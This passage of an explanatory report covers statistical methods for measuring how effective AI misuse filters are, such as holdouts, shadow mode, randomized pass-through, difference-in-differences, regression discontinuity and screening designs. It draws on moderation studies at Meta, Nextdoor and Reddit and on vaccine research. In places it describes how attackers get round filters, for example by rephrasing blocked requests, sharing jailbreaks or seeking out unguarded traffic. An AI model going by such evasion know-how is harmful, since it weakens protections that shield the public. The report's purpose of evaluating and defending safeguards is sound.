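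A holdout measures only what one safeguard adds to the others still running, as with layered safeguards in red-team tests. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticizes a Facebook experiment on these grounds. From about November 2020, Meta applied 63 emergency election measures to all users, including the experiment's control group. By one estimate, these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%.

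### Meta's integrity holdouts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publicly acknowledges running holdouts on real content. Its *Integrity holdouts* page, last updated in March 2026, says the company waits up to 28 days to enforce its rules against "a small subset" of violating content. Meta never delays enforcement against severe violations, such as imagery of child exploitation. An undated copy of the page gives a limit of 7 days, so the company has changed the limit at some point.

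The stated purpose is to provide a baseline for comparing cases where Meta has acted with cases where it has not. Meta uses the results to learn how much enforcement reduces the prevalence of harmful content and where investment would have the most effect.

Meta can hold out only posts it has recognized as violations, so the comparison measures what enforcement achieves after detection and excludes posts that Meta never detects. Suppose held-out posts average 1,000 views and promptly removed ones average 100. Enforcement then prevents 90% of the views that detected posts would otherwise get. If undetected posts account for half of all the views that violating posts would get without enforcement, it prevents only 45% overall. The page doesn't give the size of the subset or any results, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well Meta's enforcement works.

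### Two trials on Nextdoor

Outside researchers have published fuller results from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomized trials of automated filters, each with 100,000 users split evenly between a filtered group and a control group. The formula for efficacy applies directly to the number of offensive items each user saw:

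| Filter and content | Average views per user, no filter | Average views per user, with filter | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 filter, comments | 2.354 | 2.070 | 12% |
| 2023–24 filter, posts | 0.085 | 0.004 | 95% |
| 2023–24 filter, comments | 0.237 | 0.071 | 70% |

The 2022 filter did poorly because it could hide a comment only after a member had reported it, and by then many people had read it. The later filter scored posts and comments almost immediately, using Perspective, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is.

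Neither trial found a significant change in how much offensive content users wrote. In terms of the basic formula, the filters stopped more of the harm but did not reduce the number of attempts. This result applies only to filters that users don't notice, because users did not know that Nextdoor had hidden anything they wrote.

The 95% figure may overstate the filter's effect. The filter and the researchers' count of offensive posts both relied on the same Perspective score, so the count would miss any offensive post that Perspective misjudged. Members' reports are a more independent measure, and the number of viewed posts that members reported did not fall detectably. Such reports were rare, however, so the trial could easily have missed a modest fall.

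### An experiment with 8 million users in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes a much larger experiment on an Indian video and image platform with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. The experiment tested switching off the algorithm that personalizes each user's feed, which some policymakers have proposed as a way to reduce exposure to harmful content. From February 2023 until the end of the year, about 2 million randomly chosen users received posts drawn at random, while another 6 million kept the usual algorithm. Kalra excluded these control users from the company's other experiments, which avoids the difficulty with Meta's 63 measures.

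The analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi and focuses on "toxic" posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. Over the first month, users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group and shared 20% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, which accounts for part of the reduction.

The fall in sharing was smaller than the fall in viewing because users became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. The ratio of toxic shares to toxic views rose by 18%. (The two average reductions on their own would imply about 10%.) Users who had seen the most toxic content beforehand were responsible for most of this:

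| Toxic content seen before the experiment | Toxic posts viewed in a month, usual feed | Toxic posts viewed in a month, random feed | Change in toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 10 | about 13 | No increase |
| Most | 38 | about 19 | 34% fewer |

People who want harmful content thus partly offset a measure that hides it. The heaviest viewers also cut their total viewing by 23% and reported spending more time on other platforms. A company that counted only activity on its own service would therefore overstate how much harm it had prevented. In surveys after the experiment, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

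The percentages don't apply to AI systems, because a misuse filter targets harmful material directly and a random feed doesn't. But people blocked by a misuse filter might also look elsewhere, since someone determined to obtain forbidden instructions has at least as much reason to do so as someone looking for hateful videos.

### Objections to withholding a safeguard

Many researchers and companies are reluctant to run randomized tests of safeguards. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, give two reasons: content that moderators leave up may harm other people, and malicious actors could exploit the experiment. They studied 412 million Facebook comments without randomizing, by comparing comments that scored just above the threshold for removal with those that scored just below it.

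#### Harm to other people

The expected number of extra incidents is the share held out multiplied by e × A × q. In the example with 10 million users, that is 0.01 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 18 incidents a month, an increase of 9%. The percentage increase is larger when the safeguard is more effective. If a filter stops 98% of 500 attempts that would otherwise succeed, a 1% holdout raises the expected number of incidents from 10 to almost 15.

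TipTop's users had agreed to experiments in the platform's terms of service, but the people attacked in the toxic posts may not have. Users who had previously seen the least toxic content also fared worse, seeing about 3 more toxic posts in a month.

Never testing is also risky, because a company may keep trusting a safeguard that does little. Without a control group, Nextdoor could have believed that its 2022 filter was hiding most offensive comments, when it prevented only 12% of views. The case for a holdout is strongest when it is unclear whether a safeguard works and the harm is minor and reversible, and weakest when red-team tests already show a large benefit and one successful attack could kill people. Meta's time limit and its exemption for severe violations are consistent with this reasoning.

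#### Attackers who find the unguarded group

Someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance that at least one of them is in a 1% holdout. If they notice and move their activity there, they do more harm and distort the measurement. If such an attacker adds 30 incidents to the 20 in the example, the estimated efficacy rises from 90% to 96%, and the estimated threat rises from 2,000 incidents to 5,000.

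A company can keep the holdout secret, change its members often, and ban held-out users who cause harm, as it would anyone else. It can also randomize requests instead of accounts, so that no account is permanently unguarded. But then an attacker who keeps retrying will probably get through.

#### Effects that spread between groups

Random assignment gives a clean comparison only if the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. An unguarded user might post dangerous instructions that guarded users then follow, which would make the safeguard look weaker than it is. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found such an effect between users on Facebook. When the platform deleted a comment in a short thread, other participants also broke the rules less often afterwards.

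A safeguard may also deter attackers from using the service at all. Those attackers would then be missing from both groups, so the holdout would underestimate how many incidents would occur if the company removed the safeguard for everyone.

Kalra kept spillovers small by treating only 1% of TipTop's users, on a platform where people seldom follow one another. This gave creators little reason to change what they posted, so the experiment can't show how they would respond if every feed were random. Companies can also limit spillovers by randomizing whole communities or client organizations, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the estimates are less precise.

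### Tests that leave fewer people unprotected

#### Shadow mode

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training and deploying AI systems that learn by trial and error, recommends using shadow mode, which records but doesn't block, for safety-critical systems before any test that affects real users. Amazon offers a version of this as a standard option called "detect mode", in which a filter reports what it finds but takes no action, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

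Shadow mode mainly measures false alarms and running costs. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives an example from a monitor for AI agents. On its first run with live data, one rule mistook a legitimate star-rating field, shared by about ten sources, for repeated filler text. The error would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it before the monitor had any power to act. The monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one day in nine, and the lack of alarms can't show whether the monitor would catch a real failure.

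Investigators can also use shadow mode to estimate efficacy if they find incidents without relying on the filter. Suppose they confirm 200 incidents in a month, and the filter's log shows that it would have blocked 180, for an estimated efficacy of 90%. The true figure is probably lower, because users saw no refusals and so didn't rephrase their requests to get around the filter.

Testing a new filter in shadow mode raises a smaller ethical problem than a holdout because users lose no protection they already had. But if a company knows the filter works and keeps it in shadow mode for another month, everyone goes without its protection for that month. Switching an existing filter to shadow mode would amount to a 100% holdout.

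#### Letting some blocked requests through

Stripe, a payments company, has randomized only the cases its filter would block. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A fraud filter scores a million payments and normally blocks the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe instead lets through a random 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 above the cutoff, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through.

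**Efficacy = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%**

The total of 90,000 is the threat, A × q, so this method measures the same two quantities as a holdout.

Letting through 4,000 frauds is expensive, so Stripe concentrates the test near the filter's decision boundary, where its classifications are least certain. Stripe might let through 30% of payments that score 55 but only one in 10,000 of those that score 100. As in a weighted audit of conversations, the analyst weights each payment by the inverse of its chance of being let through. The estimates become unstable when some of these chances are tiny, because a single payment with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's early estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered.

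Manapat also warns that fraudsters retry, so their attempts are not independent. The remedy is to randomize by payment session, letting through either all of a session's attempts or none. This also prevents an attacker from succeeding just by repeating a request within one session.

A more cautious company could randomize only borderline cases, for example by giving some users a cutoff of 48 and others 52. That would measure how much harm comes from requests scoring between the two, which would help the company set the cutoff. It would not measure how well the filter stops obvious misuse or catches disguised requests with low scores.

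Manapat's example also shows how easily a measurement problem can be mistaken for a change in the threat. When engineers retrain the fraud model a year later, it performs much worse, mainly because the first model has been blocking payments, so the new data lack the outcomes of the frauds it stopped. People often guess instead that the fraudsters have adapted.

Stripe can detect the fraud it missed more easily than AI companies can detect missed misuse, because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, usually within weeks. Someone who obtains instructions for an attack from an AI system may not use them for months, and investigators may never trace the attack to the system.

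#### Random audits

Random audits leave the safeguard on for everyone. If reviewers sample both blocked and allowed conversations, they can estimate the share of misuse attempts the filter catches. Testers can send the blocked attempts to an unfiltered copy of the model in a closed environment to estimate how many would have succeeded without the filter.

Audits can also use planted requests. In an accidental case that Anthropic describes, its classifier for nuclear-weapons content caught deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it had been deployed. If a company regularly planted 1,000 known harmful requests in live traffic and the number blocked fell from 980 to 920, it would know that the filter had weakened, even if the threat had also changed. If the number stayed at 980, attackers could still be getting past the filter with a new disguise that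 the planted requests didn't use.

#### Random order of rollout

When a company introduces a safeguard in stages, it can randomly choose which users get the safeguard first. Suppose 10 million users would have 500 incidents a week without a new filter, and a random half of them get the filter a week before the rest. If the filter stops 90% of incidents, that half will have about 25 incidents in the first week and the other half about 250. The 95% interval for the filter's efficacy would be about 85% to 93%, slightly narrower than the interval from the month-long 1% holdout.

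The delay leads to about 225 more incidents than giving everyone the filter at once. But if the company needs two weeks for technical reasons, choosing the order at random causes no additional harm. Nextdoor combined the two designs in 2022, releasing its filter in five waves and keeping half of the users in each wave as a control group.

This method measures efficacy at launch. Once everyone has the filter, no unguarded group remains, so the company can't use the comparison to explain a rise in incidents six months later.

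#### Less serious outcomes

Because an evaluator can't wait for catastrophes, they can run a holdout on milder, more common violations instead. If minor violations are a thousand times as frequent as serious incidents, a holdout expected to contain 0.02 serious incidents should contain about 20 minor violations. The evaluator could then measure how well the filter blocks minor violations and would get an early warning if it stopped working altogether.

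To apply the result to serious harm, the evaluator must assume that the filter works equally well against serious and minor harm. That is doubtful, because people who want weapon instructions are likely to try harder than people who want an insult. Even closely related outcomes can differ. On TipTop, the apparent benefit depended on whether a researcher looked at views, shares or political attitudes.

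### What AI developers have published

Very few such tests of AI safeguards are public. No major AI developer appears to have published a holdout of a misuse filter, and only Anthropic seems to have published a shadow test. Companies may run others privately, since randomized tests of product changes are routine in the industry.

In the Anthropic test that produced the 0.05% refusal rate for its production classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much computing power the system used. A lightweight first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needed more computing power, and the combined system cleared about 99% of that traffic. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version. The researchers did not report how many of the flagged queries were really harmful, though doing so would have been a first step towards measuring the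 number of attempts.

Other announcements give figures for only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced how often biology questions made the system switch to a less capable model by about 85%. The company presents this as a reduction in false alarms, but the number of switches would also fall if the filter had begun to miss dangerous questions. Anthropic could have checked for this by giving the update to a random half of users first and having reviewers look for dangerous answers in samples from both halves.

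In May 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had become better at recognizing risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. It based this on internal evaluations that measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult cases. Like red-team scores, these results can't show how many real users the change protected.

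## Natural experiments and staged releases

An evaluator who arrives after the harm can't run a holdout. But there may have been a natural experiment, in which some users or requests had the safeguard and similar ones did not, for reasons unrelated to any test. For example, a company may have launched a filter in one country first, or set a score above which it blocks requests automatically. Because the two groups weren't assigned at random, the evaluator must rely on an assumption about how alike they were.

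### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company adds a filter in one region and changes nothing in another:

| | Incidents in the month before | Incidents in the month after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the new filter | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Region without it | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

In the first region alone, the filter seems to have cut incidents by a quarter. But incidents rose by half in the other region, where safeguards stayed the same, so the threat has probably grown. If it grew 1.5-fold in both, the first region would have had 60 incidents without the new filter, and the filter halved that number:

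**Efficacy of the new filter = 1 − (30 / 40) / (30 / 20) = 50%**

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. They often subtract instead of dividing, which assumes that the threat would have added the same number of incidents to each region. On that assumption, the first region would have had 50 incidents without the filter, and the filter prevented 40% of them. Division fits the basic formula better because the formula multiplies its terms. An evaluator should choose between subtraction and division before seeing the results.

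The 50% estimate is imprecise because the counts are small. Its 95% interval runs from about −5% to 76%. With ten times as many incidents in every cell, the interval would run from 37% to 60%.

The main assumption is that, without the filter, the threat would have followed the same trend in both regions. This is often false because companies add filters where incidents are high or rising. If the threat was growing faster in the first region and doubled there, the region would have had 80 incidents without the filter, so the filter prevented 63% of them. If the 40 incidents were instead a one-month spike above a normal level of 30, 1.5-fold growth would have produced only 45 the next month, and the filter prevented a third of them. The method also fails if the filter drives attackers into the other region. If these displaced attackers caused 5 of the 30 incidents there, the underlying threat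 grew only 1.25-fold, and the filter's efficacy is 40%.

Evaluators can check whether the two regions followed similar trends in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have affected only one region in the month the filter launched.

#### Reddit's "Great Ban"

In June 2020, the discussion site Reddit closed about 2,000 of its communities for persistent hate speech and toxic behavior. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) compared about 16,500 regular members of 15 popular closed communities with about 17,000 users of three large communities that stayed open. They examined what both groups wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, and used a classifier to score each comment's toxicity from 0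 to 1.

| | Members of closed communities | Comparison users |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting after the ban | 15.6% | About 2% |
| Change in number of comments elsewhere on Reddit | −32% | −28% |
| Average toxicity before, among those who stayed | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Average toxicity after, among those who stayed | 0.141 | 0.119 |

The comment counts show why the comparison group matters. A before–after comparison would suggest that the ban cut comments by almost a third. Dividing 0.68 by 0.72, as in the formula above, gives a reduction of only about 6%.

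The comparison group made little difference to the toxicity estimate because the group's average toxicity hardly changed. Cima and colleagues estimate that members who stayed became 4.1% less toxic. Those who left had already been more toxic, averaging 0.167. An analyst who compared all members before the ban with only the remaining ones afterwards would therefore find a fall of about 6%, part of which would come from people leaving rather than behaving better. The people who left may also have taken their abuse to other sites.

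The average change was small, but about 5% of the remaining members raised their toxicity score by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the average score. Most of them did not become much more active, which limited the harm they did on Reddit.

The 4.1% also excludes the ban's most direct effect. Before the ban, these members had posted 2.2 million comments in the 15 communities, and afterwards they could not post there.

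Cima and colleagues confirmed that toxicity in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the ban. But the ban came during the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have affected members of political communities differently from other users. The comparison communities were also much larger and more general than the closed ones. A closer match, r/donaldtrump, was unsuitable because its activity was low before the ban and surged afterward. No comparison user had posted in the closed communities, but members of the closed communities could have moved into the open ones and changed the conversation there.

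### Regression discontinuity

Many filters score each item and act when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a request that scores 0.81 is probably very similar to one that scores 0.79, but the filter blocks only the first. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below the threshold. If nothing else changes at the threshold, a jump in later harm there measures the effect of the filter's action.

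Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design to study 412 million comments that US adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted those that scored above a higher one and warned the people who posted them.

The score did not completely determine what happened. User reports could lead Facebook to delete a comment below the threshold, and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

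**Effect of deletion = jump in the outcome / jump in the share of comments deleted**

Suppose the share deleted rises from 20% to 80% at the threshold, and later violations fall by 0.06 per user. The effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1 fewer violations. The actual results for deletion were:

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offender's violations over the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
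| First-time offender's comments over the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later violations in a thread of up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in a thread of up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |

Deletion thus prevented roughly half of a first-time offender's violations over the following week. After 28 days, it still had a detectable effect on violations but not on the number of comments, so users seem to have returned to commenting while breaking the rules less often. Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behavior, although it may have protected readers. Facebook already hid many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the estimates compare deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

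The study measures a reduction in later attempts (A in the basic formula) but does not estimate e, the share of violent comments that Facebook's system stops. It also counts a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted the comment, so users who learned to word threats in ways the system missed would seem to have reformed.

An AI company could compare users whose requests scored just above and just below its filter's threshold, and count the harm that followed. As with a randomized cutoff, the result would apply only to borderline requests.

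The design fails if people can control which side of the threshold they land on. Facebook's users couldn't see their scores, and the researchers found no unusual cluster of comments just below the threshold. They also found no significant difference in earlier behavior between users on the two sides. Someone using an AI system can rephrase a blocked request until it passes, so the requests just below the threshold may come disproportionately from determined attackers. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using only each user's first request near the threshold, much as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used each user's first comment near Facebook's.

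A threshold can also apply to people. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes how researchers can compare people just old enough to qualify for a vaccine with those slightly too young. Similarly, if an AI company opened a feature only to accounts more than 90 days old, an evaluator could compare accounts aged 89 and 91 days. But patient attackers might create accounts in advance and wait until they qualify.

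### The screening method

An effective safeguard can still be running in most incidents if it covers most of the traffic, so a high share of incidents under a safeguard does not prove that it has failed. Suppose a filter covers 99% of a company's traffic and stops 90% of the attempts it screens. Of 1,000 attempts that would succeed without the filter, it screens 990 and misses 99. The other 10 are not screened, and all of them succeed. The filter was therefore running in 99 of the 109 incidents, or 91%.

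Vaccine researchers have the same problem when most people who fall ill have had the vaccine. Their solution, the screening method, compares the vaccinated share of cases with the vaccinated share of the population. With G as the share of traffic that has the safeguard and C as the share of incidents that occur under it:

**Efficacy = 1 − [C / (1 − C)] × [(1 − G) / G]**

The formula follows from the definition of efficacy. The incident rate in guarded traffic is proportional to C / G, and the rate in unguarded traffic is proportional to (1 − C) / (1 − G). Dividing the first by the second gives the leak rate, which in the example is (99 / 10) × (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.1, so efficacy is 90%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the total traffic or the number of attempts.

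*Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines against Laboratory-Confirmed COVID-19*, which used the method in Hungary, reports that researchers first applied it in 1980 and that the statistician C. Paddy Farrington popularized it in 1993. It remains in use because health agencies often already collect the data it needs. *Social Determinants and Outbreak Dynamics of the 2025 Measles Epidemic in Mexico* is a recent example of its use.

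#### When nearly everything has the safeguard

The estimate becomes very sensitive to errors when coverage is high. If the filter was running in 91% of incidents, the company must know its coverage almost exactly:

| Share of traffic with the filter | Estimated efficacy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

Cohen, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness*, found the same weakness in real data. They studied a vaccine against seven types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause meningitis and blood infections, in US children aged 19 to 35 months. They checked the screening method against a case–control study, which compares sick children with other children from the same communities:

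| Year | Vaccine coverage | All types: screening method | All types: case–control | Vaccine's seven types: screening method | Vaccine's seven types: case–control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 38% | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| 2002 | 74% | 33% | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| 2003 | 90% | −4% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| 2004 | 92% | −104% | 35% | 62% | 65% |

By 2009, the screening estimate for all types had reached −240%, as if the vaccine more than tripled the risk of disease. That year, 99 of the 100 sick children with known records had received at least one dose, compared with 97% of all children. If 10 of the 100 had been unvaccinated instead of one, the estimate would have been about 70%.

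The estimates were much steadier for the seven types that the vaccine targets. As those types disappeared, most of the remaining disease came from types it does not target. An AI evaluator should likewise count only the kinds of incident that a filter is designed to stop. If 200 incidents of a kind that the filter does not affect, 198 of them in guarded traffic, were added to the 109 in the example, the estimated efficacy would fall from 90% to 75%.

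Cohen and colleagues conclude that the screening method has a limited role as a quick first check, and that seems right for AI too. A company could do the calculation within hours of an incident report, and it would at least keep people from treating "91% of incidents got past the filter" as a measure of failure.

#### When unguarded traffic attracts different people

The formula also assumes that guarded and unguarded traffic face the same threat. If the threat per request is k times as great in unguarded traffic, the method gives:

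**Estimated efficacy = 1 − (1 − true efficacy) / k**

Attackers who know that an old version of a product has no filter will switch to it. If this makes the threat in unfiltered traffic five times as great as in filtered traffic, a filter that stops 50% of attempts will appear to stop 90%. The opposite error occurs when a company removes filters only for customers it trusts. If the threat from those customers is a tenth as great as from others, a filter that stops 90% of attempts will appear to stop none.

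### The test-negative design

Another method from vaccine research deals with differences in who gets noticed. People who get vaccinated may also be more likely to see a doctor when they are ill, which makes their infections easier to count. In a test-negative design, researchers study only people who came to a clinic with similar symptoms, and then test them. For a flu vaccine, those who test positive are the cases, and those who are ill with something else are the comparison group. Efficacy is 1 minus an odds ratio:

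**Efficacy = 1 − (odds of vaccination among positives / odds of vaccination among negatives)**

An AI version could start with accounts that outsiders have reported for abuse. Suppose some accounts have a new filter against writing malware and others don't. Investigators examine each reported account to find out whether its user obtained malware or sent spam, which the filter does not affect:

| Finding | Accounts with the filter | Accounts without it | Odds of having the filter |
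|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Spam | 400 | 20 | 20 |

The estimated efficacy is 1 − 2 / 20 = 90%. The comparison with spam replaces the coverage figure used in the screening method, so the company doesn't need to know how much traffic the filter covers. If outsiders reported half as many of the filtered accounts for both kinds of abuse, the odds would be 1 and 10, and the estimate would still be 90%.

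To use this design, a company would need:

- enough accounts without the filter
- reports that come from outside, not from the filter
- a reliable way to tell the two kinds of abuse apart
- a comparison abuse whose perpetrators are as likely to have filtered accounts as malware writers would be if the filter had no effect

The comparison abuse is the hardest part to find. According to Halloran, the key assumption for vaccines is that they don't affect other causes of the same symptoms. If the malware filter also stopped half of the spam, the filtered group would have had 800 spam accounts without it instead of 400, and the true efficacy would be 95%. If 200 of those 400 accounts belonged to people who turned to spam after the filter blocked them, the true efficacy would be only 80%. Malware writers may also try harder than spammers to find unfiltered accounts, which would make the filter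 look better than it is.

The test-negative design has performed well for some vaccines. Halloran cites studies that reanalyzed randomized trials of influenza and rotavirus vaccines as test-negative studies and got nearly the same estimates. But *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* warns that researchers must reconsider whether the design is suitable for each new use, and evaluating an AI filter would be a very new use.

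Differences in reporting cancel out only if they affect both kinds of abuse equally. *COVID‐19 vaccination status and testing rates in Finland* notes that objective outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, avoid the bias caused by differences in who seeks testing. The equivalent for AI misuse would be an attack so damaging that somebody would report it whichever account was involved.

### Staged releases

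A staged release may seem to provide a natural experiment automatically, because each wave of users gets access at a different time. The obvious measure is the number of incidents per user in each wave:

| Wave | Users | Incidents in first month | Incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Paying subscribers | 100,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Everyone | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

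The first wave provides little evidence about incident rates. With no incidents among 1,000 users, the upper 95% limit on the incident rate is about 3,000 per million, 15 times the rate in the final wave. This limit applies only to people like the partners.

Early users are usually unrepresentative because companies choose them for their low risk. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who was taking part. Trusted partners have little reason to attempt misuse and a lot to lose if they do. Different companies' first groups of users are also hard to compare. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that roughly 40 organizations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to give thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its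 cyber tools. The same number of incidents in both groups would mean very different incident rates.

The rise from 50 to 200 incidents per million is too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. The public may include a higher proportion of attackers than the subscribers did. Publicity from the general release may have increased attackers' interest, or a jailbreak may have spread. The company may have loosened its filters because of complaints about false alarms. In a typical release, several of these change in the same week.

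An evaluator can learn more by continuing to track the earlier waves after the later ones join. Suppose subscribers still cause 50 incidents per million in the month when the public causes 200. The filter then seems to work as before for subscribers, and the difference probably comes from who joined. If the subscribers' rate also rises to 200, the cause probably affects everyone, such as a weakened filter or a widely shared jailbreak. Repeating the original red-team tests would help distinguish a weakened filter from a shared jailbreak.

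Matching can also reduce the differences between waves. Halloran describes an Israeli study that paired 596,618 newly vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people, based on characteristics related to both vaccination and infection risk. Infection rates in the two groups were nearly the same for the first 10 to 14 days, which suggested a good match. An AI company could pair early users with people still waiting for access, based on characteristics such as account age and past violations, and check that the two groups had similar incident rates on an older model. This works only if some early users resemble the general public, which vetted security firms do not.

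#### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 seem ideal to compare because they use the same underlying model. Anthropic explains in its launch announcement that Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The cybersecurity filters were lifted for the first Mythos 5 users. An evaluator might hope to find the leak rate by dividing Fable 5's incident rate by Mythos 5's.

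Some invented numbers show what would go wrong:

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would succeed without the filter, per million sessions | 100 | 1 |
| Filter's efficacy | 90% | No filter |
| Incidents per million sessions | 10 | 1 |

The product with the filter has ten times as many incidents, although the filter stops 90% of attempts. The comparison is confounded because Anthropic chose the safeguards to suit the users, so the evaluator can't tell how much of the difference comes from the filter and how much from the users. Each incident with Mythos 5 might also do more harm, because its users include organizations that run critical infrastructure.

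The shared model is more useful in a laboratory, where testers can send identical tasks to both versions. In Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. But the testers didn't try to evade the filters, so the results can't be used to predict the leak rate against real attackers.

Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry filters removed but its cybersecurity filters still on. Comparing the same researchers before and after the change would remove differences between users. However, vetted researchers probably rarely attempt misuse, so the comparison would mostly show how much legitimate work the filters had prevented.

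#### Comparing the same product over time

Fable 5's release history is also hard to interpret. The model was available for only a few days in June before the export-control dispute, and returned on July 1. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, it returned with an improved safety classifier, and some paid plans included it for up to 50% of their weekly usage limits through July 7. The June launch terms had no such limit. By July, many people had also heard about the bypass. If incidents per user fell in July, the new classifier might be responsible, or people might have used the model less. If they rose, the publicity might have attracted more attackers. Counting incidents per session would correct for the amount of use but not for the other changes.

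Anthropic was still developing Fable 5's new filters while its partners used Mythos Preview, so that earlier, restricted release could not show how well the filters worked. It could show what the model was capable of and whether outsiders could gain access to it. The general release was the first large test of the filters in public use.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 presents similar difficulties. OpenAI used different safeguard configurations for different models in the preview, so a difference in their incident rates could come from the model, its safeguards or its users. The system card for the broad release describes reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities for trusted defenders and continuing to test during deployment. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the public and the partners do not use the same product, and safeguards may change after each new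 test.

The launch announcement for Fable 5 and the preview documents for GPT-5.6 mainly report precautions and pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement includes one early result from real use, that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this rate combines misuse with false alarms. To compare release waves, outsiders would need each wave's number of sessions, safeguard version, and number of incidents discovered within a fixed period. They would also need to know whether the company looked equally hard for incidents in every wave.

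#### Careful reporting of a gradual rollout

*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, shows how a company can report a rollout without claiming too much. It describes protections for software experiments rather than misuse filters. Meta's engineers test changes to its recommendation system by replaying recorded user requests. Some of these tests call the same machines that serve real users, so a faulty change can crash machines outside the test.

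The engineers introduced three guardrails. They send some test traffic to isolated copies of a service, confine other test traffic to a small group of machines, and stop experiments when monitors detect sustained problems.

Because the guardrails arrived gradually, Nadgowda and colleagues separate the period of partial coverage from the periods before and after. They also report how many of the experiments took place in each:

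| Period | Share of experiments | Burden from the targeted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | 46% | Reference level |
| During the rollout | 8% | Partial coverage |
| 81-day follow-up | 46% | None recorded |

Since the first and last periods had equal shares, a fall in the number of experiments can't explain the result. Faults also continued during the follow-up, so in terms of the basic formula, attempts had not stopped, but the recorded harm had. Nadgowda and colleagues nevertheless call this an observed outcome, "not a causal estimate" of the guardrails' effect on the underlying fault rate. Other changes at Meta could have made faults rarer or less damaging, and the paper doesn't report the absolute burden or have a comparison group without guardrails. It also excludes records with no burden value.

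The evidence is stronger for the isolated copies because it doesn't depend on comparing two periods. Over 90 days, those copies had more than 200,000 abnormal exits, mostly crashes, and isolation kept these exits from directly affecting the machines that serve users. Nadgowda and colleagues point out that many were repeats of the same crash, so the total is not a count of distinct defects. Similarly, an AI company would overstate the number of attacks it prevented if it counted every blocked retry as a separate attack.

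They are equally careful in what they claim about confining traffic to a small group of machines. They state which machines a faulty request could reach, but they don't say how many crashes this prevented, because they can't tell from their records how many other machines would otherwise have failed.

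## How attackers respond to safeguards

Comparisons between regions or release waves become less reliable when attackers notice a safeguard and change what they do. Some give up, some move to another AI system, and some learn to get past the safeguard. The number of attempts (A) and the safeguard's efficacy (e) therefore influence each other, although the basic formula multiplies them as if they were independent.

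Take the developer that forecast 1,000 attempts a month, half of which would succeed with no filter. Suppose the filter's reputation prevents a further 500 attempts from ever happening. If the developer removed the filter, it would face 1,500 attempts and 750 incidents, not the 500 incidents it would calculate from the attempts it sees now. With deterrence included:

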